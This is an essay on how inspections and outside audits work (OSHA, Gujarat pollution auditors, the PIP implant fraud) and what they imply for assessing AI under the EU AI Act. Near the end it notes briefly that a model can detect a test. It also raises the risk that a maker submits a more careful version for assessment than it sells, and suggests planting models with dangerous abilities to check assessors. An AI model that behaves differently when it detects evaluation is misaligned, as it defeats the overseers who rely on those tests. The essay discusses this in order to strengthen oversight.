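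Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that made the worker miss at least a day of work) over five years, a 9% reduction. The sample covers 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. By the fourth year after a listing, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the software chose and 28% of the others.

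The effect may be smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review published by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance. It shows a 4% fall in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, and a result that strong would turn up about 7% of the time even if inspections did nothing. This analysis doesn't correct for visits to workplaces that the software had not chosen, which hide part of the effect. A rough correction, dividing the 3% gap between the two groups by the 50-point difference in visits, gives about 6%. Other choices in the analysis must account for the rest of the difference, so a cautious estimate is between 4% and 9%.

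The inspections look worthwhile even at the low estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and everyone else about $53,500 in total, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on removing hazards.

Employers reported these injuries themselves, and an employer that has just paid a fine might report fewer. Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA audits a sample of the reports, and that employers are less likely to leave out serious injuries than minor ones. The California study found a similar effect in a different source, insurance claims.

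How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on the list. Inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer by 20% in the following year, but had no detectable effect on other injury rates or in later years. If that is right, inspections need to be repeated to keep a workplace safe.

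### Sending inspectors where the risk is

OSHA's lists also allow a fairly direct test of whether regulators should match scrutiny to risk. Before 1999, the agency chose workplaces mainly by industry. According to Li and Singleton, its inspectors found that many workplaces in dangerous industries were quite safe, so the agency began to rank workplaces by their individual records.

That injury record was about two years old by the time an inspector arrived, and a single year's figures depend partly on luck. A warehouse that normally has three injuries a year might have six in a bad year, go to the top of the inspection list, and be back at three before an inspector visits.

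Johnson and colleagues trained a computer model on data such as each workplace's size, industry and past injuries. It predicted how many injuries the workplace would have without an inspection, and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers estimated the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

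Nobody has used these predictions to send out inspectors, so the gain is simulated. It held up when the model learned only from earlier years and then ranked the workplaces on later lists. The test covers only workplaces that already had high injury rates, at least three times the national average on the typical list, so it shows how to choose within a high-risk tier but can't show how much less scrutiny a low-risk tier should get.

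A regulator therefore doesn't need to know which firms would respond best to a check, because a good forecast of harm is nearly as useful, provided it is specific to each firm. The EU AI Act's tiers are closer to OSHA's method before 1999, since every program that ranks job applicants belongs to the same tier whatever its record. Authorities can use such a tier to choose which group to look at, but it gives them very little help in deciding where to start. OSHA could do better because it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries. No authority collects anything similar about hiring software.

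*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment in India that doubled the rate of inspection at some polluting plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. In the paper's simulations, visits chosen by the regulator led plants to cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted.

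Regulators should keep some random visits. A regulator that visits only the firms it suspects never finds out what it is missing among the rest, and Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections only because OSHA had used a lottery.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

OSHA's inspectors are public officials, whereas a manufacturer chooses and pays its own notified body. The best evidence on letting firms hire their own assessors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor since 1996. The auditor measures the plant's pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator.

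The system's formal safeguards required auditors to hold a certificate renewed every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed their certificates to be withdrawn for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

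Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
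- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but engineers who measured the same plants found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract better auditors.

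About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure, that would be about 60 milligrams per litre. The plants averaged 191 on that measure, and the limit was 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules enlarge the overall difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

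The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. A plant that was 20% over the limit could therefore ignore an accurate report with little risk of punishment.

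Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution did jump when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers followed the plants for only two years, and they point out that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Eight visits to an implant factory

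The PIP scandal shows how little an outside assessor can achieve when nobody requires it to inspect. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. A notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the company's quality system under a procedure much like module H. Breast implants had been in Class III since 2003.

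Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the company, all announced. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. Even a perfect review of the design would not have exposed the fraud, because it took place in the factory.

The records could have exposed the substitution. For example, a factory that sells 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs three tonnes of gel. If its invoices from the approved supplier add up to one tonne, something else went into the other implants. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), a French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reasoned this way when it held TÜV Rheinland liable, and said the gap between the gel bought and the implants made was obvious.

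Other courts took a different view. The EU court had ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general legal duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, and had to do so only when it had evidence that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that more than 240 German decisions have gone in its favour and that a notified body could not have detected the fraud. French appeal courts disagreed with one another, and a French criminal court treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

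TÜV Rheinland may well have met its legal duties, in which case those duties were too weak. A duty to act on suspicion does little if the assessor never checks the company's records, because that is where it would find grounds for suspicion. Current device law would have required about two surprise visits to this company in the decade when TÜV Rheinland was visiting it.

### When outside checks worked

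| | Who chose and paid the assessor | Surprise | How far anyone checked the facts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace inspections | The government | Every visit | Inspectors saw the site themselves | Fewer injuries |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | None | Rarely | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, from a central fund | Repeat readings only | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | About 5% falsely within the limit, less pollution |
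| PIP | The maker | None | Nobody read the records or tested implants | Years of undetected fraud |

The evidence is strongest on who pays the auditor and whether anyone verifies the results, because the same Gujarat audit firms behaved differently when both changed. The evidence on penalties is good but less direct, since the plants that cleaned up were those that risked the heaviest penalties. The evidence for unannounced visits is weaker, because none of these studies compared them with announced ones. In Gujarat, auditors still arranged their visits with the plant, but they did not know which of their readings an engineer would repeat.

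AI assessors today meet few of these conditions. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body normally chooses and pays it, as Gujarat plants did with their auditors before the reform. New York employers also arrange their own bias audits. The main exception is for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, where the Commission assigns the notified body and the provider pays. This is the closest AI regulation comes to the Gujarat reform, but it covers only the few such systems that need outside assessment.

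The organisations that examine leading AI models are in a different position from the auditors in Gujarat. METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which an auditor in Gujarat who depended on audited firms for income would have been unlikely to do. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to be more honest in small markets where a reputation for accuracy is valuable, and the market for examining advanced AI is small. But METR needs a company's consent to examine it from the inside, and a company that dislikes a finding can choose not to invite METR back.

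Surprise inspections are harder with AI than with a factory, because the model can detect a test even if the company had no warning. An assessor would have to hide the test from both the model and the company.

Hardly anyone repeats an AI assessor's work. When New York State's auditors rechecked the city's reviews of employers, they found far more potential breaches than the city had, so repeating assessments regularly would probably uncover many missed problems. It should also be cheaper than in Gujarat, where engineers had to travel to chimneys. A second assessor could buy the product under an ordinary customer's name and run the same tests. That would also reveal whether the maker had submitted a more careful version for assessment than the one it sells.

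Most penalties do not yet apply. The AI Act's fines for high-risk systems cannot apply before December 2027, and the outside reviewers of leading AI models have no power to delay a release.

### Where the comparison fails

In all these experiments, inspectors and auditors visited sites that were already operating, found problems and came back. None tests whether firms should have to wait for an assessor's approval before they start, so the experiments support checking products already on the market more than checking them before sale.

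These experiments also depend on harm that can be measured. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's pollution reading by putting a probe in the same pipe. Unfair treatment by a hiring tool is harder to measure, but a tester can still send the tool pairs of matching applications. If an assessor reports that a model is very unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, nobody can check the report with a similar measurement. A regulator could pay assessors for agreeing with a second assessor, but this would reward them for giving whatever answer most assessors expect.

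One way to test auditors is to plant a fault for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and pays according to whether the auditor reports it. This is impractical in a dye works, where it would mean deliberately polluting a river, but AI developers already build models with dangerous abilities to test their own methods. A regulator could mix such models with ordinary ones and publish how many each assessor caught. The results would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.
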